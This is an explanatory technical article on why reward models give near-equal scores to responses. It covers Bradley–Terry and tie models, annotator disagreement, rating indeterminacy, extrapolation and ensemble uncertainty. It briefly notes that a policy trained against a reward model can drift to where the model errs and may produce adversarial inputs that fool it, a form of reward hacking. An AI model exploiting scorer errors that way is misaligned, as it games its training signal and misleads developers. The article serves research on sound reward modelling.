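# Prompts on Which a Reward Model Cannot Tell Responses Apart

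## How reward models score responses, and what a near-tie is

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and a language model's response and return a single number that should predict how favourably people would judge the response. Developers use these scores to train language models, pick the best of several drafts and filter data for later training. On some prompts, though, every candidate response gets nearly the same score.

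A reward model may give responses nearly the same score because they are equally good, because people want conflicting things from them, because its training data contained nothing similar, because the score does not reflect a quality that matters, or because the responses barely differ. These causes call for different remedies, but the scores alone are not enough to tell them apart.

### The training loop

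Reward models are used mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that usually comes after a language model can already answer questions in a sensible format. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual recipe. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In this last step, the language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over possible responses.

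Each training round starts with a batch of prompts. The policy samples one or more responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses that score above some baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. A response's advantage is its score minus the baseline, and the sign and size of the advantage determine the direction and strength of the change. The next round samples new responses from the slightly changed policy, and the process repeats for thousands of batches or more.

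Left to itself, this loop would push the policy anywhere the scores are high, including places where the reward model is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting objective as

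average score − β × KL(policy, reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They give two reasons for it: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained mostly on choices between two responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare each pair on a scale from "much better" in one direction to "much better" in the other. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call them equally good. The researchers left out that option to make annotators look harder at small differences. They then averaged the three most similar labels for each pair, rounded the result, and dropped the 22 percent of pairs that came to zero. A reward model trained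 on such data is given no examples of ties. Some preference models have a separate outcome for ties, which the next section covers.

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If the strength is written as exp(r), where r is the score, and the fraction is divided through by exp(r_A), the result is

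P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training adjusts the reward model to make this probability high for the choices people made, by minimising the average of −log P over the pairs in the data.

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a contract clause. The policy produces four summaries, and the reward model scores them as follows.

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 2.31 |
| B | 2.29 |
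| C | 2.30 |
| D | 2.28 |

The largest gap, between A and D, is 0.03, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.5075 that a person would prefer A. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. It would take about 17,000 independent human comparisons to reduce the 95 percent margin of error to 0.75 percentage points, which is how far the preference for A is from an even split.

That figure would be a real frequency only if the reward model were calibrated, meaning that among all pairs to which it assigns 0.5075, people choose the first response 50.75 percent of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) checked this kind of property for models on RewardBench 2, a common test in which the scorer must pick the best of four responses. Calibration varied between models and correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy, so a high leaderboard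 rank does not guarantee that a model's implied probabilities match real frequencies.

### Why only gaps within a prompt count

If the reward model had added 100 to all four scores, the gap between A and D would still be 102.31 − 102.28 = 0.03, and the formula would still return 0.5075. The same holds for any constant c, since (r_A + c) − (r_D + c) = r_A − r_D. The constant may also differ from one prompt to the next. Bradley–Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for a given prompt.

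Rafailov and colleagues make this precise by calling two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions imply the same preferences, and they also lead to the same trained policy. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(score / β).

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies each of these terms by exp(c / β), and this common factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to one. In practice, developers set the overall level of the scores by convention. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes shifting the reward model's output so that responses written by human labellers scored zero on average.

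So scores of around 2.3 are no evidence that the four summaries are good, since four excellent or four useless summaries could get the same scores.

Some reward models learn by regression, predicting a rating such as 3 out of 4 for each response on its own, so the ratings determine the level. The level can also carry information in pairwise-trained models. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models, three of each kind, to pick the top 30 percent of responses from a pool that spanned many prompts. It then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. The selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a human rating scale of 0 to 4, and the largest drop was for a pairwise-trained model. The level evidently carried some information about quality on that dataset.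 This matters for filtering data across prompts, but it doesn't help in choosing between A and D, which share the same prompt and therefore the same level.

### What counts as nearly the same

Reward variance is the usual measure of how far a reward model separates the responses to one prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the variance of the scores over responses that the current policy samples for that prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled responses. The four summaries have a mean score of 2.295 and a variance of 0.000125 (a standard deviation of about 0.011), but four samples give only a rough estimate of the variance over the policy's full distribution.

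Two features of this definition are easy to miss. Reward variance belongs to a reward model and a policy together: the same scorer can spread out one policy's responses and bunch up another's. It also depends on units. If every score doubles, the variance quadruples, and nothing about the responses has changed. (Low variance has consequences for how fast a policy learns, and methods that standardise scores within a prompt undo some of them while creating others; both subjects have sections of their own.)

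Whether a gap of 0.03 is small or large therefore depends on what it is compared with, and one option is the reward model's own scale. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for "a winner at Wimbledon 2019" and scored eight names, six of them correct, with two well-known open reward models. Skywork gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won a title. ArmoRM scored all eight names between 0.031 and 0.084. The researchers treated gaps below a set tolerance as ties, using 3 for Skywork and 0.008 for ArmoRM. The gap between A and D is a hundredth of Skywork's tolerance but nearly four times ArmoRM's.

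A better yardstick, where it is available, is the scorer's noise, meaning how much the score moves when nothing relevant has changed. Part of the noise is numerical. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three reward models on different hardware and at higher numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or better. That is close enough for most purposes, but a correlation of 0.9996 still allows a scatter of almost 3 percent of the scores' overall standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 1, the scatter would be about 0.03, as large as the whole gap between A and D.

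Wording is usually a bigger source of noise. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the inputs to leading reward models in ways that should not have changed how two responses ranked. In one case, changing a few words while keeping the meaning reversed the ranking. Paraphrasing prompts and responses with a language model lowered a conventionally trained reward model's ranking accuracy by 5 percentage points on ordinary chat and by almost 12 on safety questions. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because automatic paraphrasing can slightly change the meaning. Still, one response in each of these pairs was supposed to be better, and an ordering based on a score difference of 0.03 seems unlikely to be any more stable.

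LLM judges, general language models that developers prompt to grade responses in place of a trained reward model, are noisy in a different way. A judge that answers with a digit from 0 to 4 has only five possible scores, and its answer can change from one run to the next. Averaging repeated runs gives a finer scale, but when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten runs of two commercial judges, 27 percent of the pairs of responses to the same prompt still tied exactly for one judge and 36 percent for the other. Coarse scales also produce ties when people do the rating. Wang and colleagues found that when annotators had given two responses the same helpfulness rating, a direct comparison still produced a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases.

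The remaining yardstick is the scorer's usual gap on other prompts. If the scores of four responses typically span two points, a span of 0.03 is unusual and worth investigating. The usual gap has to be measured within prompts, because average scores also differ between prompts, and including those differences would overstate the usual gap. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that in the HelpSteer2 data, differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in six reward models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings. At 64 percent, the typical standard deviation within a prompt is only 60 percent of the standard deviation of all scores together.

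A standard deviation does not fully describe a spread of scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined the scores of 8,192 responses to each of several prompts and reports that they need not follow a bell curve. A policy could produce responses with nearly equal scores almost every time and a far better response once in a thousand tries, which a sample of four would very likely miss.

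A near-tie can be defined as a set of responses to one prompt whose scores differ by no more than the reward model's noise or a stated tolerance. Suppose that rewording a contract summary without changing its meaning typically moves this reward model's score by 0.1. Then A, B, C and D are a near-tie, and it means very little that A scored highest.

### Five situations behind the same four scores

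A near-tie is defined only by the scores, not by what produced them. Scores of 2.31, 2.29, 2.30 and 2.28 could have at least five quite different causes, and more than one can apply at once.

1. The summaries are equally good. Each gives the parties' duties and deadlines correctly, and a reader would be as well served by any of them. The near-tie is then the right answer.

2. Readers want opposite things. A and C are terse, while B and D go through every condition; a manager in a hurry wants the first kind and a lawyer wants the second. If the training labels came from both sorts of reader in equal numbers, the scores can come out level even though hardly anyone is indifferent.

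3. The reward model's training data contained no contracts. This is a failure of coverage, which is how well the training data represent the prompts and responses that the model has to score. One summary may be much better than the rest, and the scores reflect little more than the fact that all four are fluent paragraphs of similar length.

4. Summary A misstates the notice period, giving thirty days where the contract has ninety, and the score does not respond to the error. Accuracy about such terms is then an omitted quality: it matters to people and leaves the score unchanged. The training data may have included plenty of contracts, and A still comes out on top.

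5. The four texts are almost identical. The policy has produced one summary four times, with a synonym swapped here and a comma moved there, so there is next to nothing for any scorer to separate. A better summary may well exist, but the policy did not sample it.

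## Responses that are equally good, or that people disagree about

Most preference data record only which response somebody picked. Two summaries that readers like equally can therefore look the same in the data as two where half the readers prefer one and half prefer the other.

### What a forced choice does to a true tie

Suppose two summaries are equal in every way that matters, and annotators must still pick one. If they pick at random, a large group's choices split evenly. The Bradley–Terry formula fits an even split with a reward difference of zero, so given enough labels, the reward model correctly scores the two summaries as equal.

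Datasets rarely have that many labels per pair. Three annotators who choose at random will all agree one time in four, and they will always produce a majority. A dataset that keeps only the majority choice therefore records every tie as a win. The training loss for a win, −log P, keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so each of these random labels pushes the scores of two equally good responses apart. Over many similar pairs, these effects mostly cancel. But a large model that goes through the same data several times can also memorise individual labels, and this loss does not penalise it for doing so.

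Annotators' choices between equally good responses may also be biased. If they tend to pick the longer of two equal summaries to save time, a reward model trained on their labels will learn to prefer length, even though none of them would defend that preference.

### A preference model with ties

The statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed an extension of Bradley–Terry in 1967 that gives ties their own probability. It adds one parameter, θ, which is at least 1:

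P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B)).

Swapping A and B gives the probability that B wins, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Dividing through by exp(r_A) gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula with log θ subtracted from the gap r_A − r_B. One interpretation is that annotators perceive the gap with some noise and report a preference only when the perceived gap exceeds log θ.

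At equal scores, each response wins with probability 1 / (1 + θ), which leaves (θ − 1) / (θ + 1) for a tie. With θ = 1 there are no ties and the model is plain Bradley–Terry. With θ = 2 a tie has probability 1/3, and with θ = 5 it has 2/3. The full set of probabilities for θ = 2 looks like this:

| Score gap (A − B) | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
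| 0.03 | 34.0% | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| 1 | 57.6% | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 6.6% | 2.4% |

A tie is most probable when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie label pulls them together, whichever is higher. No single label in plain Bradley–Terry has that effect.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analysed what happens when people's preferences follow the model with ties but the labelling form has no tie option. They assume that annotators who see a tie choose at random, so that half of the tie probability goes to each side. If the true gap is 1 and θ = 2, annotators choose A in 71.0 percent of cases (57.6 percent from real preferences and 13.4 percent from ties), which Bradley–Terry converts into a gap of 0.90. With θ = 5, the same true gap becomes 0.58. True ties stay at zero, but every real difference shrinks, and small differences shrink most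 in proportion. At θ = 5, a gap of 0.1 shrinks by 44 percent and a gap of 5 by 19 percent. If the assumption is roughly right, forced choices make some modest but real preferences look like near-ties.

The experimental support is thinner than the theory. In a simulation with a known true reward, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained with ties recovered the true gaps better than a Bradley–Terry model, by 0.021 on average at θ = 2 and 0.035 at θ = 10. They also added a correction based on their formula when training on HH-RLHF, a public set of more than 160,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies with no tie option. A very small language model's accuracy at predicting the human choice rose from 53.3 to 60.4 percent. Since the correction never changes which of two responses is ahead, it could not have this effect with unlimited data and a perfect fit, so the gain presumably comes from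 how a small model learns from limited data. (They also trained language models directly on tied pairs, which belongs with preference-pair training.)

One study used two language models to judge whether the paired replies in HH-RLHF were equally good, because the researchers had no large human-labelled dataset with ties. Llama 3 found 847 ties and Qwen2 found 3,553, about four times as many but still only about 2 percent of the pairs.

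The dataset includes some pairs that few people would care to rank. When a user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, one reply asked what kind of running the user was interested in and the other asked what kind of program the user was looking for. Ten reward models trained on the data gave these two replies an average gap of 0.003. The same models also averaged a gap of zero between two answers about the themes of *Oliver Twist* that are much harder to call a tie, since one lists several themes while the other rambles about poverty and family life.

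### Equal, or impossible to compare

Someone who declines to choose between a terse summary and a thorough one may think they are equally good, or may have no settled way of weighing brevity against completeness. Philosophers and economists call the first attitude indifference and the second incomparability. The usual way to tell them apart is the small-improvement test, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed at length.

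Fixing an awkward sentence in the terse summary, A, gives a version, A+, that everyone agrees is a bit better. If A and the thorough summary, B, were exactly equal, A+ would also be better than B, because whatever beats A also beats its equal. So if the person still cannot say whether A+ or B is better, A and B were not equal. Chang argues that such options can be "on a par", meaning comparable without being equal or ranked, while other philosophers think the comparison is merely vague, but the test rules out equality on either view.

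The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok argued in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?* (2006) that enough choices from enough sets of options can reveal whether a person is indifferent between two options or indecisive. If the person is indifferent, one option can replace the other in any set without changing the person's other choices, but this may not be true if the person is indecisive.

Real annotators may miss a small improvement, and then A+ and B will look tied even when A and B are equally good. It therefore makes sense to check that annotators reliably prefer A+ to A before comparing A+ with B.

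Single scores cannot represent incomparability, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked. Suppose annotators choose A+ over A 95 percent of the time but split evenly on both A against B and A+ against B. If the data contain each comparison equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.66 for A+, 0 for B and −0.66 for A. These scores predict that people choose A+ over B 66 percent of the time, although they split evenly. They also understate the preference for A+ over A, predicting 79 percent instead of 95. So a reward model may give responses that people cannot rank moderately different scores, rather than nearly equal ones, because of how each response did against others.

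### What recorded ties mean in practice

The largest collections of recorded ties come from arena websites, where a user asks two anonymous language models a question and picks the better answer or declares a draw. The sites compute ratings from these "battles" much as chess federations do from games, and a draw moves the two models' ratings closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned whether draws should have this effect. They studied three public datasets of 24,000 to 106,000 battles, roughly 30 to 40 percent of which were draws.

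A draw seems to be poor evidence that two models are equally able. For four rating systems, skipping the updates after draws improved predictions of later battles by 0.5 to 3 percent in relative terms, even though those battles still included draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

Draws were more strongly associated with the question than with the two models' ratings. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on questions with a subjectivity of 0. The closeness of the models' ratings barely predicted draws, which were rarer only among the tenth of battles with the widest rating gaps, by 4 to 11 percent.

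This makes sense, since a strong model and a weak one will both name the capital of France correctly. On easy questions with a definite answer, a reward model should often give the responses nearly equal scores. The effect is modest, though. If draws otherwise occurred 35 percent of the time, a risk ratio of 1.37 would raise that to 48 percent, and users would still pick a winner in about half of the battles on the easiest questions. The study also codes every draw as the same outcome, so it doesn't distinguish draws between two good answers from draws between two useless ones.

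### Whether reward models score equal answers equally

Easy questions with several right answers can also be used to test reward models, because people can say in advance which answers are equally correct. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) wrote 102 such prompts by hand, with some help from AI models, for the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2*. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

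The score for this subset combines two requirements. Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 3.0 and 0.5, and the incorrect answer "brown" 0.3. These scores meet the first requirement but not the second, because the margin between "green" and "brown" is 0.2 and the spread between "red" and "green" is 2.5. A policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" much faster than it learned to avoid wrong answers. Because the rule compares one gap with another, it doesn't depend on the units of the scores.

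Scores on Ties varied widely, and a good overall score did not guarantee a good one on Ties. A Skywork model had the highest overall average, 84.1 out of 100, and scored 81.2 on Ties. A smaller Skywork model averaged 75.5 but scored only 67.4 on Ties. The highest Ties score in the published ranking was 90.6, from an LLM judge called LMUnit.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and the choice of training data made a large difference. A model based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 on Ties after training on one preference dataset, 56.0 after training on another, and 87.6 after training on both. Combining the same datasets raised the score of a Llama model of similar size only from about 70 to 76. Repeated passes over the data had mixed effects. At a high learning rate, one model's Ties score fell from 40.3 to 35.8 to 31.1 over three passes, as would happen if it were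 memorising arbitrary preferences between equally good responses, although its average on the other subsets also fell. At a lower rate, further passes raised the Ties score.

The subset covers only short questions whose right answers are easy to list, and some evaluations leave it out because they are built around finding one best response, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) did. For essays or contract summaries, somebody would first have to establish that two responses really are equally good. (How often reward models give equal answers the same score within a tolerance is a separate measurement, covered with the methods for merging small gaps.)

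### How opposed preferences cancel out

In the earlier example, the manager wants a terse summary (A) and the lawyer wants one that includes every condition (B). Suppose half of the annotators are managers, for whom A is better by 2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, and half are lawyers, for whom B is better by 2 points. Managers choose A 88 percent of the time and lawyers choose it 12 percent of the time. Together they choose A 50 percent of the time, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero, as it would be if every annotator chose at random.

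Labels for equally good responses can be told apart from labels for responses people disagree about only if the dataset records who gave each label. A manager or a lawyer who was asked the same question twice would give the same answer about 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone tossing a coin. Most reward models are trained without a record of who gave each label, because developers pool the labels.

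The difference in reward is exactly zero only if the annotators are also split evenly between managers and lawyers. If 70 percent were managers, A would win 65 percent of the comparisons and its reward would be 0.63 higher. This would look like a mild general preference for A and hide the lawyers' strong objection.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement between annotators as one case of a broader problem called hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is hidden context. So is the instruction the annotator was following, if a developer combines comparisons made for helpfulness with those made for harmlessness.

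They proved that in this situation a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to fit any scores. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against the alternatives. Two responses with equal Borda counts get the same score, however strongly people feel about them.

One of their simulations shows how much two such responses can differ in average value. Its options are numbers between 0 and 1. An option a below 0.8 is worth a to everyone, and an option above 0.8 is worth 2a to half of the population and nothing to the other half. Option 0.9 is worth 1.8 to the first half, so it beats 90 percent of the options there. In the second half it loses to everything below 0.8 and ties with the rest, which counts as beating 10 percent. Averaging the two halves gives a Borda count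 of 0.5. Option 0.4 beats 40 percent of the options in the first half and 60 percent in the second, so its Borda count is also 0.5. The two options should therefore get the same score, although their average values are 0.9 and 0.4. In the experiment, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average value.

When the split is uneven, the response that most people prefer can score higher even if the other has a greater average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Say the information is worth 10 to each low-income user and −1 to each of the others, who make up 80 percent of users. The average benefit of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80 percent of the comparisons favour leaving it out.

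Another of their theorems shows that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data. The Borda ranking does agree with the ranking by average value if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every response in the same way. Careless clicking might fit that description, but the difference between managers and lawyers does not.

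### What annotators disagree about

For a long time, public datasets released only one combined label per pair, which hid how common such conflicts are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels for two of these datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four annotators, who could also call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response separately, so the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between ratings.

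A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Of 500 MultiPref pairs held back for testing, 178 were diverging, and in 74 of those, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

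The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and coded the reasons. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
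| Refusing for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors and hallucinations | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements reflect differences in what people want. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another asked for a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", which annotators had to judge mostly by taste. When a response contains an error, annotators may instead disagree because some missed a mistake that others caught. The samples were small, and coding the causes of disagreement took judgment. When three of the researchers coded the same pairs, their agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

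In the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained, disagreement between annotators did not reliably lead to near-equal scores, which makes near-ties less useful as a sign of disagreement. A Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.80 on pairs where they diverged. The average was 0.82 on pairs with strong preferences in both directions, and 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

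Majority labels explain some of this, since a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote produce the same label. Training on every individual label made the model less confident on all types of pairs, with average probabilities of 0.67 on agreed pairs, 0.66 on diverging pairs and 0.58 on ties. The model still did not distinguish diverging pairs from agreed ones.

The researchers also tested whether a small score gap signals disagreement. They measured how often a randomly chosen diverging pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which people agreed. This statistic is called AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5. Six single-score reward models, each tested on one or both datasets, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. On these data, a near-tie was not evidence that people disagreed, and if anything was slight evidence that they agreed.

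LLM judges did no better. With a standard comparison prompt, a judge named a winner in 73.1 percent of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators agreed and 73.8 percent of those on which they diverged. When annotators disagreed over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. A developer who had deliberately chosen a cautious policy would lose points on a test scored by such a judge, for reasons that many people would reject.

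### Scoring a response with a distribution

One remedy, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. The model outputs either a mean and a variance or a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A summary that managers love and lawyers reject can then have the same mean as one that everyone finds acceptable, but it would have a much wider spread. The spread is meant to capture hidden context, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, needs a separate estimate.

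They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured the share of variation in scores that came from the responses themselves, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance version, the share was 0.89 when training on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on both together. The lower share on the combined data shows that the model had detected the conflict between the two criteria, even though nobody had labelled it.

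Zhang and colleagues changed the method to use all of the annotators' labels. Their model predicts a normal distribution of scores for each response and uses these to compute a distribution for the difference. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the share that annotators gave. The advantage over a three-way tie model such as Rao and Kupper's is that the training target for four annotators who all call a tie differs from the target for four who split two against two with strong preferences.

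The model flags disagreement when its distributions for the two responses are wide and have similar means. It reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences about as accurately as a standard reward model. The earlier version scored 0.55 and 0.57 and predicted preferences much less accurately. A third design, which predicts the share of annotators who will give each rating from 1 to 5, had the highest AUROC on HelpSteer2, at 0.65, but predicted preferences slightly less accurately. These results improve on scores below 0.5, but a detector that ranks a disputed pair above an agreed one 65 percent of the time will still make many mistakes on individual prompts.

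Averages over many responses may be more useful. The researchers used the rating-based model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, by how divisive five leading models' responses were. On 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time.

### When one person would accept either answer

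Instructions are often loose enough that one annotator can see a case for several ratings. An annotator asked which summary is "more helpful" might reasonably answer A if the user is in a hurry and B if the user is about to sign the document. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from a tie, where the annotator has a single opinion that the two responses are equally good. It also differs from disagreement, because it can occur within one consistent person.

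They compare two ways of asking. A forced-choice form makes raters select one option, while a response-set form lets them select every option they consider reasonable. Take three groups of raters comparing A and B:

- In one group, half accept only A and half accept only B.
- In another, 35 percent accept only A, 35 percent accept only B, and 30 percent accept either.
- In the last, everyone accepts either.

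If people who accept either response pick one at random when forced to choose, all three groups produce an even split. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that the sets of answers raters find reasonable can be recovered from forced choices only if the form has a separate option for every set that a rater might have.

The way people break such ties also affects which LLM judge appears to be best. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, the judge that agreed most with forced-choice human ratings sometimes performed 30 percent worse than the one chosen with response sets. On a task about toxic comments, the best judge by response sets ranked second to last by forced choice. Human raters and language models had resolved the unclear cases differently, and the forced-choice comparison counted this as error.

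A "tie" button helps only if the instructions define it. If raters are told to press it whenever either choice would be reasonable, the form covers all three possibilities in the example. Without that instruction, some raters will press it because the summaries are equally good, some because both are poor, and some because they can't decide.

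## Responses unlike the reward model's training data

A reward model can also give responses nearly equal scores because its training data contained nothing like them. Suppose the model that scored the four contract summaries was trained on comparisons of chat replies and short stories. Annotators usually preferred fluent text, so the model learned to reward fluency. But no training pair contrasted a correct notice period with an incorrect one, so the training loss did not depend on how the notice period affected the score. The model's scores for contract summaries are therefore extrapolated from chat replies and stories.

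### Why extrapolation can be flat or steep

Most reward models end in a linear layer. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two features, one for fluency and one for getting the notice period right. If the training pairs differ only in fluency, they determine the fluency weight but not the other one.

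The free weight's final value depends on details of the training. Developers often add a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Because the训练 data doesn't affect the free weight, the penalty brings it near zero, and a summary with the wrong notice period scores about the same as a correct one. Without the penalty, the weight stays close to its random starting value, which could favour either summary by a little or a lot, with no basis in the data.

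There is some evidence that flat outputs are common. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The outputs tended to drift towards a constant, often close to the best choice for a network that must give the same answer for every input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's fixed bias terms. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the same drift would move all responses towards the same score and produce near-ties.

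Kang and colleagues did not test reward models, though, and only one of their datasets was text. The pattern also did not hold on adversarial inputs, meaning inputs designed to fool the network. A policy trained to get high scores may well produce such inputs.

### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

Uncertainty about the free weight is epistemic, because comparisons of summaries with right and wrong notice periods would remove most of it. Uncertainty about whether the next annotator will be a manager or a lawyer is aleatoric, or irreducible, because more labels from the same mix of people would not reduce it. It is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, since a model that also received the annotator's profession could predict the annotator's choice much better.

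*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing estimates of uncertainty in reward models, gives the standard way to separate the two. Take a set of reward models that are all plausible given the training data. In terms of variance,

uncertainty about a label = disagreement between the models' predictions + average uncertainty within each model's prediction.

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, each response has one fixed score, so all of the aleatoric uncertainty is in the annotators' choices. Any uncertainty about the score is therefore epistemic.

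Suppose five reward models fit the training data about equally well. Here are two sets of gaps that they might give between summaries A and B:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | +1.2 | −0.9 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Case 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.016 |

The mean gap is 0.02 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at average scores would see the same near-tie. But in case 1, one model predicts that 77 percent of people would choose A, and another predicts that 75 percent would choose B. The training data did not determine which response should score higher, which suggests that it lacked similar comparisons. In case 2, all five models give the two summaries nearly equal scores.

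### Why to measure disagreement on gaps

The table uses gaps between scores because the scores include an arbitrary constant. One model might score A at 2.31 and B at 2.29, and another might score them at −4.10 and −4.12. The standard deviation of A's score across these two models is 4.5, but the gap between A and B is 0.02 in both.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that these constants also make the median or minimum score across several models meaningless. To fix this, they penalise the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every model's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* does the same for its ensembles. The models' score levels may still not match on a prompt unlike any in the training data, so the gaps between responses' scores remain the safer measure.

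In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and Gopalan attribute such variation to small datasets and to randomness in training that stops after a pass or two through the data. That may be right, but scores for a single response don't show how far apart a model would score two responses. Some of the variation could also be harmless, if some models score all responses higher than others do.

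### How the estimators work

The most direct way to get several plausible models is to train an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random seeds and sometimes in their samples of the data. The standard deviation of their gaps estimates epistemic uncertainty. Because training many large models is expensive, developers often share one frozen network and train several small heads on top of it. They can also train several LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the network's layers. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads or 8 adapters, and penalised each one for moving away from its random starting point. Where the data determine the score, they outweigh this penalty and the members agree. Elsewhere, the members stay near their different starting points and disagree.

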